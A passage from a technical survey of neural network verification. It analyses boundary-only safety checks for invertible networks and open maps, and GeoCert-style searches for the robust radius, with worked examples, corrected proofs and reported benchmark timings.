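To prove this, let Y be the set of outputs N(X), and suppose some output y in Y is unsafe. The part of the unsafe set that contains y is unbounded, while Y is bounded, so this part extends beyond Y. Since S is closed, the unsafe set is open, so a path of unsafe points leads from y to a point outside Y. Let p be the last point on the path that belongs to Y. There are points outside Y arbitrarily close to p, so p lies on the edge of Y and must be the output of some input on the edge of X. But every input on the edge of X has a safe output, which contradicts p being unsafe.

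Robustness specifications meet the new condition. If an output vector is unsafe, some rival class j scores at least as high as the correct class. Raising the score of j without limit keeps the output unsafe, so the unsafe set has no bounded connected component. Requiring strictly positive margins makes S open instead of closed, but the proof still works because it uses closedness only to find a path of unsafe outputs, and raising the score of j gives such a path.

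When an affine layer after the invertible network computes the class scores, the condition applies to the features that enter that layer. Each margin is an affine function of these features, so the safe features form a convex set. Every closed convex set meets the condition, because a point outside the set can move straight away from its nearest point in the set forever without entering the set. All the safe sets in Liang and colleagues' experiments on invertible networks are convex, so the flaw does not affect those results.

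It could affect collision avoidance. If a drone must stay outside a ball-shaped obstacle, the safe positions are all of space except the ball. This set is simply connected, but the unsafe part is bounded, so the set of the drone's possible positions could surround it.

One extra check per hole is enough. If the edge check succeeds, no edge output lies in the hole, so the hole is entirely inside or outside the output set. The verifier can therefore pick any point in the hole and run the network backwards from it. If the resulting input lies in X, it is a counterexample. If not, no input in X produces an output in that hole.

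For networks that are not invertible by design, Liang and colleagues use interval arithmetic to show that the Jacobian determinant, which measures how the network scales small volumes, is never zero on the input set. This guarantees that the network is one-to-one near each point. It does not guarantee a homeomorphism, although the papers treat it as sufficient. For example, the map (x, y) ↦ (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has determinant e²ˣ, which is never zero, yet for any x it gives the same output at y = 0 and y = 2π. The determinant test still supports a sound edge check, because the repaired proof needs only that every edge point of the output set comes from the edge of the input set, and being one-to-one near each interior point guarantees this.

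### Where the "unknown" verdicts come from

Skipping the interior does not make verification incomplete when the network and safe set meet the repaired conditions. A verifier that could compute the edge outputs exactly would always settle whether the property holds. If all those outputs were safe, the property would hold for the whole input set by the theorem, and if one were unsafe, the edge input that produced it would be a counterexample.

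The published algorithm returns "unknown" because it over-approximates the edge outputs. As with ordinary input splitting, dividing the faces more finely helps if the property holds with a margin.

The algorithm also never returns "unsafe", although that result would be easy to add. If a property is false under these conditions, at least one counterexample lies on the edge, so a search for counterexamples can also ignore the interior.

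Another way to prove a property false is to compute an inner-approximation, a set that contains only outputs the system can actually produce. If it includes an unsafe output, the property fails. In *Inner-approximate Reachability Computation via Zonotopic Boundary Analysis*, Ren, Liang and colleagues (2024) do this for differential equations, one time step at a time. They over-approximate the states reached from the whole starting set, and separately those reached from its edge. They then shrink the first set until it no longer touches the second. What remains is in one piece and doesn't cross the edge of the true reachable set, so it lies either wholly inside or wholly outside. They determine which by following its centre backwards in time and checking whether it lands in the starting set.

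### How the cost grows with dimension

Suppose a verifier divides each axis of an n-dimensional box into k equal parts. The whole box then has kⁿ cells. The edge has 2n faces, each with kⁿ⁻¹ cells, so the ratio of edge cells to whole-set cells is

2n·kⁿ⁻¹ / kⁿ = 2n/k.

Edge checking saves work at a given k only if k is greater than 2n. In the two-input example, n = 2 and k = 100, so the edge needs 400 cells and the whole set needs 10,000. For an invertible network on a 784-pixel image with k = 2, the edge needs 784 times as many cells as the whole set. The two methods would break even at k = 1,568, where both would need too many cells to check.

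Checking only the edge of such an image box also doesn't give much tighter bounds, because each face fixes only one pixel. Without any splitting, the verifier would compute 1,568 bounds instead of one, each on a set almost as difficult as the original.

Input sets with more complicated shapes can have many more faces. Ren, Liang and colleagues work with zonotopes, which generalise boxes by allowing more edge directions than dimensions. For a zonotope with p edge directions in n dimensions, they find the faces by going through every choice of n − 1 independent directions. Each choice gives a pair of opposite faces. A five-dimensional zonotope with 10 directions can have 420 faces, while a five-dimensional box has 10.

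### What the experiments found

Liang and colleagues give running times at several values of k for two of their experiments, so the formula can be tested on both. One uses a neural ODE whose paths form a spiral in the plane. The other uses a network with two inputs, two outputs and five hidden layers of 10 sigmoid neurons. The table shows the time for the edge divided by the time for the whole set.

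| Parts per axis, k | Predicted ratio, 4/k | Spiral neural ODE | Sigmoid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 8.94 | 3.76 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 3.32 | 1.93 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.43 | 1.26 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.80 | – | 0.77 |

The sigmoid network stays within about 6% of the prediction. The neural ODE is much slower than predicted on coarse divisions, but it also breaks even at about k = 4.

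The savings at any single k are therefore small in these experiments. Most of the benefit comes from the edge needing a smaller k. For the sigmoid network, the edge check succeeded with 20 segments (k = 5), while the whole-set check needed 64 squares (k = 8). Including failed attempts at coarser divisions, the edge check took 85.8 seconds and the whole-set check took 306.1, a saving of 72.0%. For the spiral, the edge check needed 16 segments and the whole-set check needed 49 squares, and the saving was 72.2%. Counting only the successful attempts, the savings fall to 70.2% for the sigmoid network and 67.1% for the spiral.

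The total time for the sigmoid network covers only the rounds of computing output bounds, not the work of proving that the network is invertible. Liang and colleagues call the determinant test "computationally prohibitive" in practice. Neural ODEs don't need the test, so the spiral is the fairer demonstration.

Both comparisons also use a uniform grid for the whole set, whereas branch and bound would split only the pieces that fail. An invertible network maps the interior of the input set to the interior of the output set, which is usually farther from the unsafe outputs, so large interior pieces could often pass without further splitting. The saving over a good branch and bound verifier is probably smaller than 72%, but the papers do not measure it.

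The advantage is smaller with three inputs. On a network with five hidden layers of five neurons each, the edge check succeeded without splitting any of the input cube's six faces, while the whole-set check had to split the cube into eight parts. The edge check took about 35% less time on each of three input sets, partly because the whole-set check's time included a failed first attempt.

The largest example is a 12-dimensional neural ODE that models a controlled cartpole, a cart balancing a pole. It and the spiral come from *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (2022). The whole-set check failed on the unsplit input box, whereas the edge check returned "safe" from the 24 unsplit faces after about 7,400 seconds. Halving the box along every axis would give 4,096 pieces, far more than the number of faces, but halving it along only four axes would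 give 16, which is fewer. Liang and colleagues report no running time for a successful whole-set check, so the experiment shows that the edge check can work in 12 dimensions but not that it is faster.

### Does hardness in five dimensions rule out fast edge checks?

In *Iterated Narrow Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) claim that exact verification is intractable even for neural ODEs with five dimensions. They construct a ReLU network with four neurons per layer that simulates a Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, when repeatedly applied to its own output. They then translate the network into a neural ODE. The verification problem is to decide whether any path from a convex starting region enters a convex target region. With a limit of T steps, the problem is NP-complete if its size grows in proportion to T, and complete for NEXP, a class that contains much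 harder problems than NP, if T is written in binary. With no limit, no algorithm can always solve it.

The ODE result applies to a numerical approximation with steps of size 1, not to the continuous path that the differential equation defines. Bournez and colleagues acknowledge that the two can differ, and leave open whether the continuous paths of this kind of neural ODE can simulate a Turing machine.

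The translation also appears to have a gap that matters for invertible networks. It relies on a lemma about layers with invertible weight matrices and leaky ReLU activations, which multiply negative inputs by a small positive number instead of setting them to zero. Any stack of such layers is a homeomorphism. But an ordinary Turing machine can overwrite a 0 or a 1 with the same symbol, making two different tapes identical. A network that simulates this step exactly sends two inputs to one output, which no homeomorphism can do. The proof applies the lemma without showing that its condition holds. Using reversible Turing machines, which never merge two configurations, might close the gap, but the proof is for Turing machines in general.

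Even if the result holds, edge checking cannot skip any points in its hard cases. The starting regions in these cases fix some coordinates at zero. They are therefore flat in the five-dimensional space and have no interior, so every point is on the edge.

A simpler construction shows that edge checks are hard in general, although not in a fixed number of dimensions. Take any ReLU network that computes a margin m(x) on a box X, and define

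M(x, t) = (x, t + m(x)) for x in X and t in [0, 1].

M is a homeomorphism, because subtracting m(x) from the last output recovers t. Requiring the last output to be positive defines a safe set without holes. Since t is never negative, the whole input set meets this requirement exactly when m is positive everywhere on X. The face t = 0 is a complete copy of the original problem, so an exact edge check for M is at least as hard as exact verification of the original network. If m is the function g from earlier, the input set is the rectangle [−1, 1] × [0, 1], and the last output reaches its lowest value, −0.5, in the middle of the bottom side.

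## Other networks: removing part of the interior, and open maps

Most networks are not homeomorphisms, either because they have fewer outputs than inputs or because they fold the input set. Liang and colleagues offer two ways to reduce the work of verifying such networks. The first skips the parts of the interior where the network provably does not fold, and checks the rest along with the edge. The second checks only the edge, and applies to networks whose layers never get wider. For both, it is enough that small changes to an interior input can move its output in every direction, which is a weaker condition than invertibility.

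### Dropping interior cells

The first method divides the input set into small cells and uses interval arithmetic to bound the Jacobian determinant on each one. The determinant reaches zero where the network folds. The method drops every cell whose interval excludes zero and that does not touch the edge of the input set, then over-approximates the outputs of the remaining cells. It returns "safe" if all of these over-approximations lie in the safe set and "unknown" otherwise.

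Liang and colleagues try this on the network with seven hidden neurons whose output set has an edge that comes partly from the interior of the square [−1, 1]². They divide the square into 40,000 cells, of which 31,473 pass and 8,527 fail. Of the cells that pass, 544 must stay because they touch the edge of the square. That leaves 9,071 cells to propagate, or 23% of the total.

A simpler function, F(x, y) = (x², y) on the same square, shows why the failing cells matter. Its Jacobian determinant is 2x, so it folds the square along the line x = 0. On a 10 by 10 grid, the two columns next to that line fail, and the other 48 of the 64 interior cells pass and can be removed. Suppose the outputs u and v must satisfy u + v² > 0.5. The left side equals x² + y², which is at least 1 on all four sides of the square but 0 at the centre. Checking only the edges would return "safe", whereas this algorithm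 keeps the cells around the centre and returns "unknown".

### What the Jacobian test proves

The theorem behind the method assumes that the network is a homeomorphism on the whole dropped region. The test does not establish this, because a non-zero determinant shows only that nearby points have different outputs. For example, F sends both (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0) to (0.25, 0), although the determinant is non-zero at both points.

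The earlier map (eˣ cos y, eˣ sin y) has the same problem. On the rectangle with x from 0 to 1 and y from 0 to 7, it wraps the rectangle around the origin slightly more than once, because 7 is greater than 2π. The outputs fill a ring with inner radius 1 and outer radius e. The left and right sides of the rectangle map to the two circles that bound the ring, and the top and bottom sides map to segments that cross it. Some edge inputs therefore land in the interior of the output set, though no interior input lands on its edge.

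The "safe" verdict depends only on the second fact, as it did for the edge check. If some output is unsafe and the safe set meets the repaired condition on holes, the earlier proof shows that some output on the edge of the output set is unsafe. No dropped cell can produce that output, so a kept cell must, and the algorithm returns "unknown". A "safe" answer is therefore sound under this condition, although the published theorem does not cover it.

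### When the test saves time

To bound the determinant, interval arithmetic must first bound the input to every neuron, which is most of the computation in an ordinary interval pass, and then multiply matrices of derivatives. If the verifier also uses intervals to bound the outputs, as in the 40,000-cell example, testing a cell takes about as long as propagating it, so dropping 77% of the cells might save no time. Liang and colleagues give no running times for this example.

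The test is more useful when propagation is slow. Another experiment uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved edges, on N5, a non-invertible network with two inputs, two outputs and three hidden layers. The whole-set method needed 50 cells and took 47.3 seconds. The removal method propagated 54% of the input set in 25.2 seconds and spent another 10.4 seconds on the Jacobian test, for a total of 35.6 seconds, a saving of 24.7%. Without the time spent on the test, the saving would have been 46.6%.

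This was close to the best case. The coordinates of the dropped region fit a 10 by 5 grid of squares, and the method dropped 23 of its 24 interior squares. If the test ran only on those 24, it took about 0.43 seconds per square, while propagating a square took 0.95 seconds. At these speeds, the method saves time only if at least 46% of the interior squares pass the test.

In an earlier experiment, Liang and colleagues dropped 56.25% of the input set, but this reduced the time by only 12%, from 0.0522 to 0.0459 seconds. They do not say whether the shorter time includes the test.

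In a high-dimensional box, only a small share of the cells are interior and can be dropped. If each of n axes is divided into k equal parts, the share of cells that don't touch the boundary is (1 − 2/k)ⁿ. With 200 parts per axis, this is 98% for two inputs but 0.04% for 784. For a 784-pixel image, each axis would need about 2,260 parts for half of the cells to be interior.

### Open maps: checking only the edge again

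An open map sends every open set to an open set. Unlike a homeomorphism, it can have fewer outputs than inputs. For example, (x, y) ↦ x + y maps the unit square to the interval [0, 2]. The values 0 and 2 come only from the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), while the rest of the square's edge lands inside the interval. For an open map, every edge output comes from an edge input, so checking only the edge of the input set is sound under the same condition on holes as before.

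Liang and colleagues prove that a network is an open map if it meets three conditions:

1. No layer is wider than the one before it.
2. Every weight matrix has full rank, meaning that its rank is as large as its dimensions allow.
3. Every activation function is continuous and strictly monotonic, so it always increases or always decreases.

Under the first two conditions, a layer's affine step can produce any small change in its output from some small change in its input. A strictly monotonic activation then maps different values of each coordinate to different outputs. Each step is an open map, so the composition of these steps is also open.

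Computing a matrix's rank takes far less work than bounding a determinant over many cells, and the result holds for every input set. Full rank is also common. Liang and colleagues found that almost all their randomly generated layers had it. Nguyen, Mukkamala and Hein (2018) argue in *Neural Networks Should Be Wide Enough to Learn Disconnected Decision Regions* that trained weights are very unlikely to lose rank, because the set of lower-rank matrices has measure zero and training adds noise.

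ReLU fails the third condition because it sends every negative number to zero, so the open interval (−2, −1) becomes a single point. Sigmoid, tanh and leaky ReLU all satisfy the condition.

### A worked example with a wider hidden layer

A network that widens at first can still contain an open map in its later layers. Liang and colleagues give a sigmoid network with two inputs, hidden layers of four and three neurons, and two outputs. The input set is [−0.5, 0.5]². The step from two inputs to four neurons breaks the first condition, so the method passes the whole square through that layer using intervals, and gets the box

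[0.5437, 0.8487] × [0.5995, 0.7481] × [0.7426, 0.9300] × [0.2731, 0.3641].

The remaining layers have widths 4, 3 and 2 and form an open map, so the method can propagate the box's eight faces instead of its interior. The table compares this with ordinary interval arithmetic on the whole box.

| | First output | Width | Second output | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | [0.8952, 1.2753] | 0.3801 | [−0.2896, 0.2783] | 0.5679 |
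| Eight faces | [0.9040, 1.2640] | 0.3600 | [−0.2656, 0.2449] | 0.5105 |
| Reduction | | 5.29% | | 10.11% |

The paper's text gives the two percentages in the opposite order, but the printed intervals settle which is which.

Eight interval passes are a lot for this improvement. With the paper's printed weights, ordinary interval arithmetic on the four quarters of the original square needs only four passes and gives widths of about 0.27 and 0.31, reductions of 28% and 45%. Splitting the inputs works better here because it shrinks the box before the first layer, where interval arithmetic starts to ignore that the four neurons depend on the same two inputs. Each face of the hidden box, by contrast, fixes one neuron and leaves the other three at their full ranges.

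### Experiments on open maps

Liang and colleagues also compared edge checks with DeepZ, a tool that propagates zonotopes, on six networks. They generated all the weights at random and measured the widths of the output bounds instead of verifying a safety property.

| Layer widths | Faces of the input box | Average reduction in width |
|---|---|---|
| 4-4-3-3-2 | 8 | 10–13% |
| 5-4-4-3-3-2 | 10 | 11–18% |
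| 50 down to 10, in steps of 5 | 100 | 7–13% |
| 50 down to 10, in steps of 4 | 100 | 8–23% |
| 80 down to 60, in steps of 4 | 160 | 2–4% |
| 80 down to 62, in steps of 3 | 160 | 3–6% |

The ranges cover different sizes of input box. The paper's summary claims reductions of 25% to 40% against DeepZ, higher than any average in its tables. The paper gives no running times for this comparison, so a reader cannot tell whether splitting the whole box into 160 pieces would have worked better than propagating 160 faces.

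The results against Verisig 2.0, which uses polynomials with error bounds, are stronger. On the two smallest networks, checking the edge made the bounds 24% to 81% narrower on average. It was faster in three of the six comparisons and slower in the other three.

### Why the smallest margin lies on the edge

Open maps have a useful consequence for classifiers. Let h(x) be the output of the last hidden layer, and let w and b be the output layer's weights and constants for each class. The margin of the correct class c over a rival j is

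margin(x, j) = (w_c − w_j) · h(x) + b_c − b_j.

If the hidden layers meet the three conditions and w_c differs from w_j, the margin is an open map to the number line. The output layer can have any number of classes, because each margin is a single number.

For any input x inside the perturbation box, a small ball around x maps to an open interval that contains margin(x, j), so some nearby input has a smaller margin. The margin therefore has no local minimum in the interior. Since a continuous function on a closed, bounded box has a minimum, the margin must reach its minimum on the faces of the box. If every margin is positive on the faces, the classifier is robust throughout the box.

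For a 784-pixel image, this replaces one problem with 784 free dimensions by 1,568 problems with 783 each. The argument can sometimes continue on the faces. Suppose the first hidden layer has 100 neurons, and its weight matrix keeps full rank when some pixels are fixed. The margin is then still an open map on any face with at least 100 free pixels, so its minimum lies on the boundary of that face. Repeating this step leaves faces with only 99 free pixels, but there are more than 2⁶⁸⁵ of them.

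A search for counterexamples gains little either, because assuming that at least one pixel in the worst image has changed by the full amount ε still leaves almost the whole search to do.

A cell-by-cell version could be more practical. If interval arithmetic shows that, throughout a cell, the margin always increases or always decreases as one pixel gets brighter, no minimum lies inside that cell. This test needs one row of derivatives instead of a determinant, and it also works for ReLU networks when the bounds cover every possible on/off pattern.

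### ReLU networks that are no wider than their input

For margins, ReLU does not have to be excluded. In *On decision regions of narrow deep neural networks*, Beise, Dias Da Cruz and Schröder (2018) proved that if no layer of a network is wider than the input, each connected piece of a decision region (the set of inputs that receive a given class) extends to infinity. A misclassified piece that begins inside a box must therefore cross the box's edge. Their theorem covers both strictly monotonic activations and ReLU.

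The same is true of the smallest margin, by an approximation argument. We replace each ReLU with a leaky ReLU that has a tiny slope for negative inputs, add spare neurons until every hidden layer is as wide as the input, and adjust the weights very slightly so that every matrix has full rank. (Beise and colleagues also pad the layers and adjust the weights.) The new network's smallest margin lies on the edge of the box. As the slope and the weight adjustments shrink to zero, the new network's margins approach the original ones everywhere in the box, so the original margin cannot be smaller inside the box than its minimum on the edge.

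A ReLU margin can still have flat local minima in the interior. For example, ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] is zero everywhere from −1 to 0, but the endpoint −1 has the same value, so checking the endpoints is enough. The theorem doesn't apply to the earlier function g(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) − 0.5 because it has one input and two hidden neurons.

The digit classifier with 60 hidden neurons that Xu and colleagues traversed is narrow enough for an edge check. The ACAS Xu networks are too wide, with 5 inputs and hidden layers of 50 neurons, although an edge check would require the least computation in five dimensions. Many convolutional networks are also too wide. For example, a first layer that turns a 32 by 32 colour image into 16 maps of the same size has 3,072 inputs and 16,384 outputs.

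### What narrow networks cannot learn

Boundary checks are sound on these networks because the networks cannot represent an unsafe region surrounded by a safe one, which is the failure the checks would miss. Beise and colleagues show that this limits what the networks can learn. For example, if a continuous function equals −1 at the centre of a cube and 1 everywhere on its boundary, no network in their class, however deep, can stay within 0.5 of that function throughout the cube.

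Nguyen and colleagues prove a stronger restriction under nearly the same conditions as the open-map theorem. They also require each activation function to take every real value, which leaky ReLU does but sigmoid does not. Every class then has a single connected decision region, because the inputs to the output layer that favour a given class form a convex set, and this set stays connected when traced back through the earlier layers. Such a network cannot learn a class made up of two groups of inputs that other classes completely separate.

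For this reason, Nguyen and colleagues recommend that at least one layer be wider than the input, which would rule out the general edge check. The restriction may matter less for image classifiers, because Nguyen and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that the decision regions of one ImageNet classifier are connected anyway.

### Networks whose bounds come from two corners

A more recent design avoids the limit on width and needs only two corners of the input box. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (Fingerhut, Koller and Althoff, 2026) builds a network as the difference of two subnetworks, P(x) − Q(x). Both subnetworks have weights that are never negative and activations that never decrease, so neither P nor Q can decrease when an input increases. On a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, every output lies between P(a) − Q(b) and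 P(b) − Q(a). Computing both bounds takes one pass through the network at each corner, whether the box has 2 dimensions or 784.

The bounds depend on how the network divides its function between P and Q. For example, the function 1 − |x − 1| on [0, 2] rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Its bounds are [−2, 2] if P(x) = x and Q(x) = 2 max(x − 1, 0), but [−1, 1] if P(x) = min(x, 1) and Q(x) = max(x − 1, 0). Fingerhut and colleagues therefore penalize wide bounds during training.

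In the experiments, training brought the width to within 0.5% of the smallest that any such division allows. On deep networks, the bounds were 5.1% wider than those of α-CROWN, the version of α,β-CROWN that tunes only the slopes, but took orders of magnitude less time to compute. Predictions were slightly less accurate than those of ordinary networks in six of seven comparisons. The tests cover regression and dynamical systems, so they do not show how well the design would work for image classifiers.

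Even the best division can leave the bounds too wide, because their width is at least the function's total rise and fall along some increasing path through the box. For 1 − |x − 1| that total is 2, although the true outputs span only 1. A verifier would have to split the interval [0, 2] to prove that this function stays above −0.5 on it. Splitting at x = 1 gives the exact range on both halves with the better choice of P and Q.

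## GeoCert: searching outward from an example to the nearest decision boundary

GeoCert, which Jordan and colleagues published in 2019, computes how large an input set around a correctly classified example can be before the predicted class changes. It starts at the example and visits linear regions in order of distance until it reaches the decision boundary. It works for any ReLU network, whereas an edge check is sound only for certain networks and determines only whether one given input set is safe.

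GeoCert computes the robust radius of the example x₀, the distance from x₀ to the nearest point of the decision boundary. The network is locally robust at x₀ for every ε below this radius, so the radius determines local robustness for all values of ε. Comparing networks at a single ε can be misleading. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) compared two digit classifiers on training images that they classify correctly. At ε = 0.012, the first was robust on 93% of its images and the second on 100%. At ε = 0.04, the first was robust on 66% and the second on 49%.

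### The queue and the stopping rule

GeoCert keeps only the part of each linear region where every margin is at least zero. This part is a polyhedron, and its flat sides are called facets. On a switching facet, one neuron's input is zero, and that neuron is in the opposite state in the region on the other side. A decision facet is part of the decision boundary.

The distance from x₀ to a facet is the distance to the facet's nearest point. A linear program finds this distance when it is measured as the largest change to any coordinate, and a quadratic program finds it when it is Euclidean.

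1. Find the region that contains x₀ and put its facets in a priority queue, a list that always releases the item with the smallest distance first.
2. Remove ("pop") the nearest facet from the queue.
3. If it is a decision facet, return its distance as the robust radius and stop.
4. If it is a switching facet, enter the region on the other side, unless the search has already visited it, and add that region's facets to the queue. Go back to step 2.

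### A network with one neuron

Suppose the margin is

g(x, y) = 0.4 − y + ReLU(0.3 − x),

and the example is the origin, where the margin is 0.7. The neuron is on to the left of the line x = 0.3 and off to the right.

In the left-hand region, g = 0.7 − x − y. The region has two facets:

- The switching facet is the part of the line x = 0.3 with y ≤ 0.4. Its nearest point is (0.3, 0), at distance 0.3.
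- The decision facet is the part of the line x + y = 0.7 with x ≤ 0.3. Its nearest point is (0.3, 0.4), at distance 0.5.

GeoCert pops the switching facet at 0.3 and enters the right-hand region, where g = 0.4 − y. This adds another decision facet, the part of the line y = 0.4 with x ≥ 0.3. Its nearest point is also (0.3, 0.4), so both remaining facets are at distance 0.5. GeoCert next pops a decision facet and returns a robust radius of 0.5.

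The full line x + y = 0.7 comes slightly closer to the origin, about 0.495 away at (0.35, 0.35). But that point lies in the right-hand region, where the left-hand formula does not apply and the true margin is 0.05. GeoCert therefore has to measure the distance to the facet itself. Fromherz and colleagues' method measures the distance to the whole line instead, which takes less computation but can lead to an "unknown" answer.

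GeoCert has a decision facet in its queue from the start, but it cannot stop until it pops one. Consider a second margin,

h(x, y) = 0.7 − x − y − ReLU(x − 0.3).

The function h equals g in the left-hand region, so the search starts with the same two facets. In the right-hand region h = 1 − 2x − y, and its zero nearest the origin is (0.4, 0.2), about 0.447 away. Stopping at the first decision facet found would give a radius of 0.5, which is too large. GeoCert pops the switching facet first, finds the nearer decision facet behind it, and returns 0.447.

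### Why the first decision facet popped is the nearest

Suppose GeoCert pops a decision facet at distance d, but some misclassified input p is closer than d. The straight line from x₀ to p starts in the visited area and ends outside it, because the visited area contains no misclassified inputs. So the line crosses the frontier, the border of the visited area, at a point no farther from x₀ than p.

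The facet at that crossing point is still in the queue. If GeoCert had already popped it, the region behind it would belong to the visited area (for a switching facet) or the search would have ended (for a decision facet). But its distance is less than d, so GeoCert would have popped it before the facet at d. This is a contradiction, so no misclassified input is closer than d.

The argument relies on the frontier consisting of whole facets, which is true because linear regions fit together face to face. The frontier therefore has at most as many pieces as the visited regions have facets in total. Jordan and colleagues show that overlapping polyhedra can produce far more pieces by constructing k slabs in n dimensions, each with only two sides, whose union has a border of roughly kⁿ⁻¹ convex pieces.

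### What the search skips, and what an interrupted search proves

GeoCert skips all regions that lie entirely beyond the robust radius, but with distance as the priority, it must visit every region that comes closer. It therefore searches the whole interior of the ball around x₀ to find the decision boundary, which makes it a frontier search rather than a boundary-only method. An example close to the decision boundary may need only a few regions, while a very robust example can need a great many. *Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) cites an upper bound on the expected number of regions in a network that is exponential in the smaller of the number of inputs and the number of neurons.

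The distances of the popped facets never decrease, so the latest distance is always a proven lower bound on the robust radius. In the example with g, if the search stops after its first pop, we know that the radius is at least 0.3, and the decision facet already in the queue shows that it is at most 0.5.

GeoCert can also use these bounds to answer a query about a fixed ε. It can return "safe" once it pops a facet farther away than ε, and "unsafe" once it finds a decision facet nearer than ε. A network has finitely many regions, so one of these eventually happens unless the distance to the nearest decision boundary is exactly ε. The method is therefore complete.

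Most of the computation goes into finding facet distances, because a region can have as many facets as the network has neurons. A known counterexample at distance U from x₀ reduces this work, since facets farther away than U can be ignored. Checking whether a neuron's hyperplane comes within U of x₀ takes far less time than solving a convex program. To find a small U quickly, Jordan and colleagues run a standard gradient attack from several random starting points, then move each counterexample in a straight line towards x₀ until it is close to the decision boundary.

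### Using the size of the margin to skip nearer regions

A region can be near x₀ and still be far from any change of class. GeoCert can use this if it has a Lipschitz bound L, an upper limit on how much the margin changes per unit of distance. If the margin at a point z is m, the decision boundary is at least m/L away from z. Jordan and colleagues therefore offer a second priority, to be minimised over each facet:

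‖z − x₀‖ + margin(z)/L.

When there are several rival classes, the second term is the smallest such ratio among them. Moving one unit directly away from x₀ raises the first term by one and lowers the second by at most one, so the priority never decreases along the way and the earlier proof still works. The second term is zero on a decision facet, so GeoCert still returns the exact distance.

The margin of g changes by at most √2 per unit of Euclidean distance, so a radius of at least 0.7/√2, or about 0.495, is proved before the search begins. The priority of the switching facet rises from 0.3 to 0.495, which is still below 0.5, so GeoCert visits the second region anyway.

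The reduction in the number of regions varied across real networks. For a network with 40 hidden neurons that classifies all ten digits, the average fell from 90.3 to 27.5. For a 70-neuron network that only separates the digits 1 and 7, it fell from 5.1 to 4.2.

### The 2019 experiments

The main experiment used two networks that separate 1s from 7s, one with hidden layers of 10, 50 and 10 neurons and the other with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each. On 128 images, Jordan and colleagues compared GeoCert with a mixed-integer solver, which also computes the exact radius, and with Fast-Lip, which quickly computes a lower bound on the radius from a Lipschitz constant.

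| Hidden neurons | Distance | Average radius | Fast-Lip bound | GeoCert time | Mixed-integer time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Largest pixel change | 0.191 | 0.136 | 1.30 s | 0.95 s |
| 40 | Largest pixel change | 0.187 | 0.132 | 4.03 s | 0.69 s |
| 70 | Euclidean | 1.555 | 1.289 | 4.79 s | 4.03 s |
| 40 | Euclidean | 1.607 | 1.319 | 21.85 s | 5.83 s |

The mixed-integer solver was faster in all four comparisons, by a factor of 1.2 to 5.9. GeoCert took longer on the network with fewer neurons, probably because it had to visit more regions there.

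The exact nearest counterexamples that GeoCert found were on average 31.6% closer to the original example than those found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, even though that attack is designed to find small changes.

GeoCert's claimed advantage was the lower bound it gives when time runs out. On a network with three hidden layers of 20 neurons, neither GeoCert nor the mixed-integer solver finished within five minutes. GeoCert's lower bounds for the five images in the paper ranged from 1.356 to 2.499, while the solver proved 1.0 for two of the images and 2.0 for the other three. But the solver tried only the radii 0.5, 1, 2, 4 and so on, so it could not have reported a bound of 1.5 or 2.25 however fast it was. GeoCert's bounds were also 3% to 28% higher than Fast-Lip's for all five images, and the choice of radii does not affect that comparison.

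### LayerCert and pruning

Lim and colleagues published LayerCert, a direct successor to GeoCert, a year later. When GeoCert enters a region, it measures the distance to the facets created by every layer at once. LayerCert starts with the larger regions defined by the first layer alone, and divides a region into second-layer pieces only when that region reaches the front of the queue. The linear programs for the first layer are smaller because they leave out constraints from later layers. Lim and colleagues prove that, apart from certain ties in distance, LayerCert never solves more convex programs than GeoCert when both use the same distance priority.

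The layered search also allows pruning. If interval arithmetic shows that no decision boundary crosses a first-layer region within the current upper bound on the radius, LayerCert discards that region and all the pieces inside it. A linear lower bound on the margin can similarly rule out half of the input space.

The experiments covered 12 networks with up to 200 hidden neurons, again on 1s and 7s. With both kinds of pruning, LayerCert was between 1.9 and 6.5 times faster than GeoCert with the Lipschitz priority. On a network with three layers of 20 neurons, the average time fell from 90.2 to 22.6 seconds. Lim and colleagues left a detailed comparison with branch and bound to future work, so these results do not show whether LayerCert would beat the mixed-integer solver that was faster than GeoCert in 2019.

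### Bracketing the radius with a complete verifier

Any complete verifier can approximate the same radius by bisection. A network that is robust at one distance is robust at every smaller distance, so each "safe" answer raises the lower bound on the radius and each "unsafe" answer lowers the upper bound.

The robust radius for g is 0.4 when distance is measured as the largest change to either coordinate. Bisection starts with the range 0 to 1 and first tries 0.5 (unsafe), 0.25 (safe), 0.375 (safe) and 0.4375 (unsafe). Three more queries narrow the radius to between 0.398 and 0.406.

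Bosman and colleagues used this approach on 12 networks that classify digits, the widest with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, and chose it partly because it works with any verifier. They searched a grid of 200 distances, which should take at most eight queries per image, but it took 12.7 on average because a query that runs out of time or memory does not narrow the range. The average image took 2.7 hours, with a limit of one hour per query.

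Running two queries at once, and cancelling one if the other made it unnecessary, cut the waiting time by 31% but used 25% more processor time. With this version, a failed query widened the final range for only 61 of 2,301 image-network pairs.

Larger networks were much harder to verify, even for α,β-CROWN. On a traffic-sign classifier with 1,024 neurons per hidden layer, failed queries widened the range for 63% of the test images. After adversarial training, which adds counterexamples to the training data, this share rose to 85% and the average width of the range rose from 0.010 to 0.029. On a similar network for small colour images, the verifier could not resolve any query for 30% of the images before adversarial training and 62% after it.

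Bosman and colleagues attribute the many failures to how hard queries are near the robust radius. The smallest margin there is close to zero, so the verifier needs very tight bounds. Bisection moves closer to that radius with every step.

Basic bisection also starts each query from scratch, whereas GeoCert keeps all its earlier results as its search expands. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) recovers part of this advantage. When its verifier proves that no counterexample within a given distance has a certain combination of neurons on and off, it records the combination. Later queries at smaller distances can skip that combination, since it is impossible there too. The record doesn't help at larger distances, where the combination might become possible.

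They tested this on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 neurons, computing each radius to within 0.001. The average time per image fell from 315.6 to 233.5 seconds, and the number of images solved within the time limit rose from 160 to only 185 out of 1,000.

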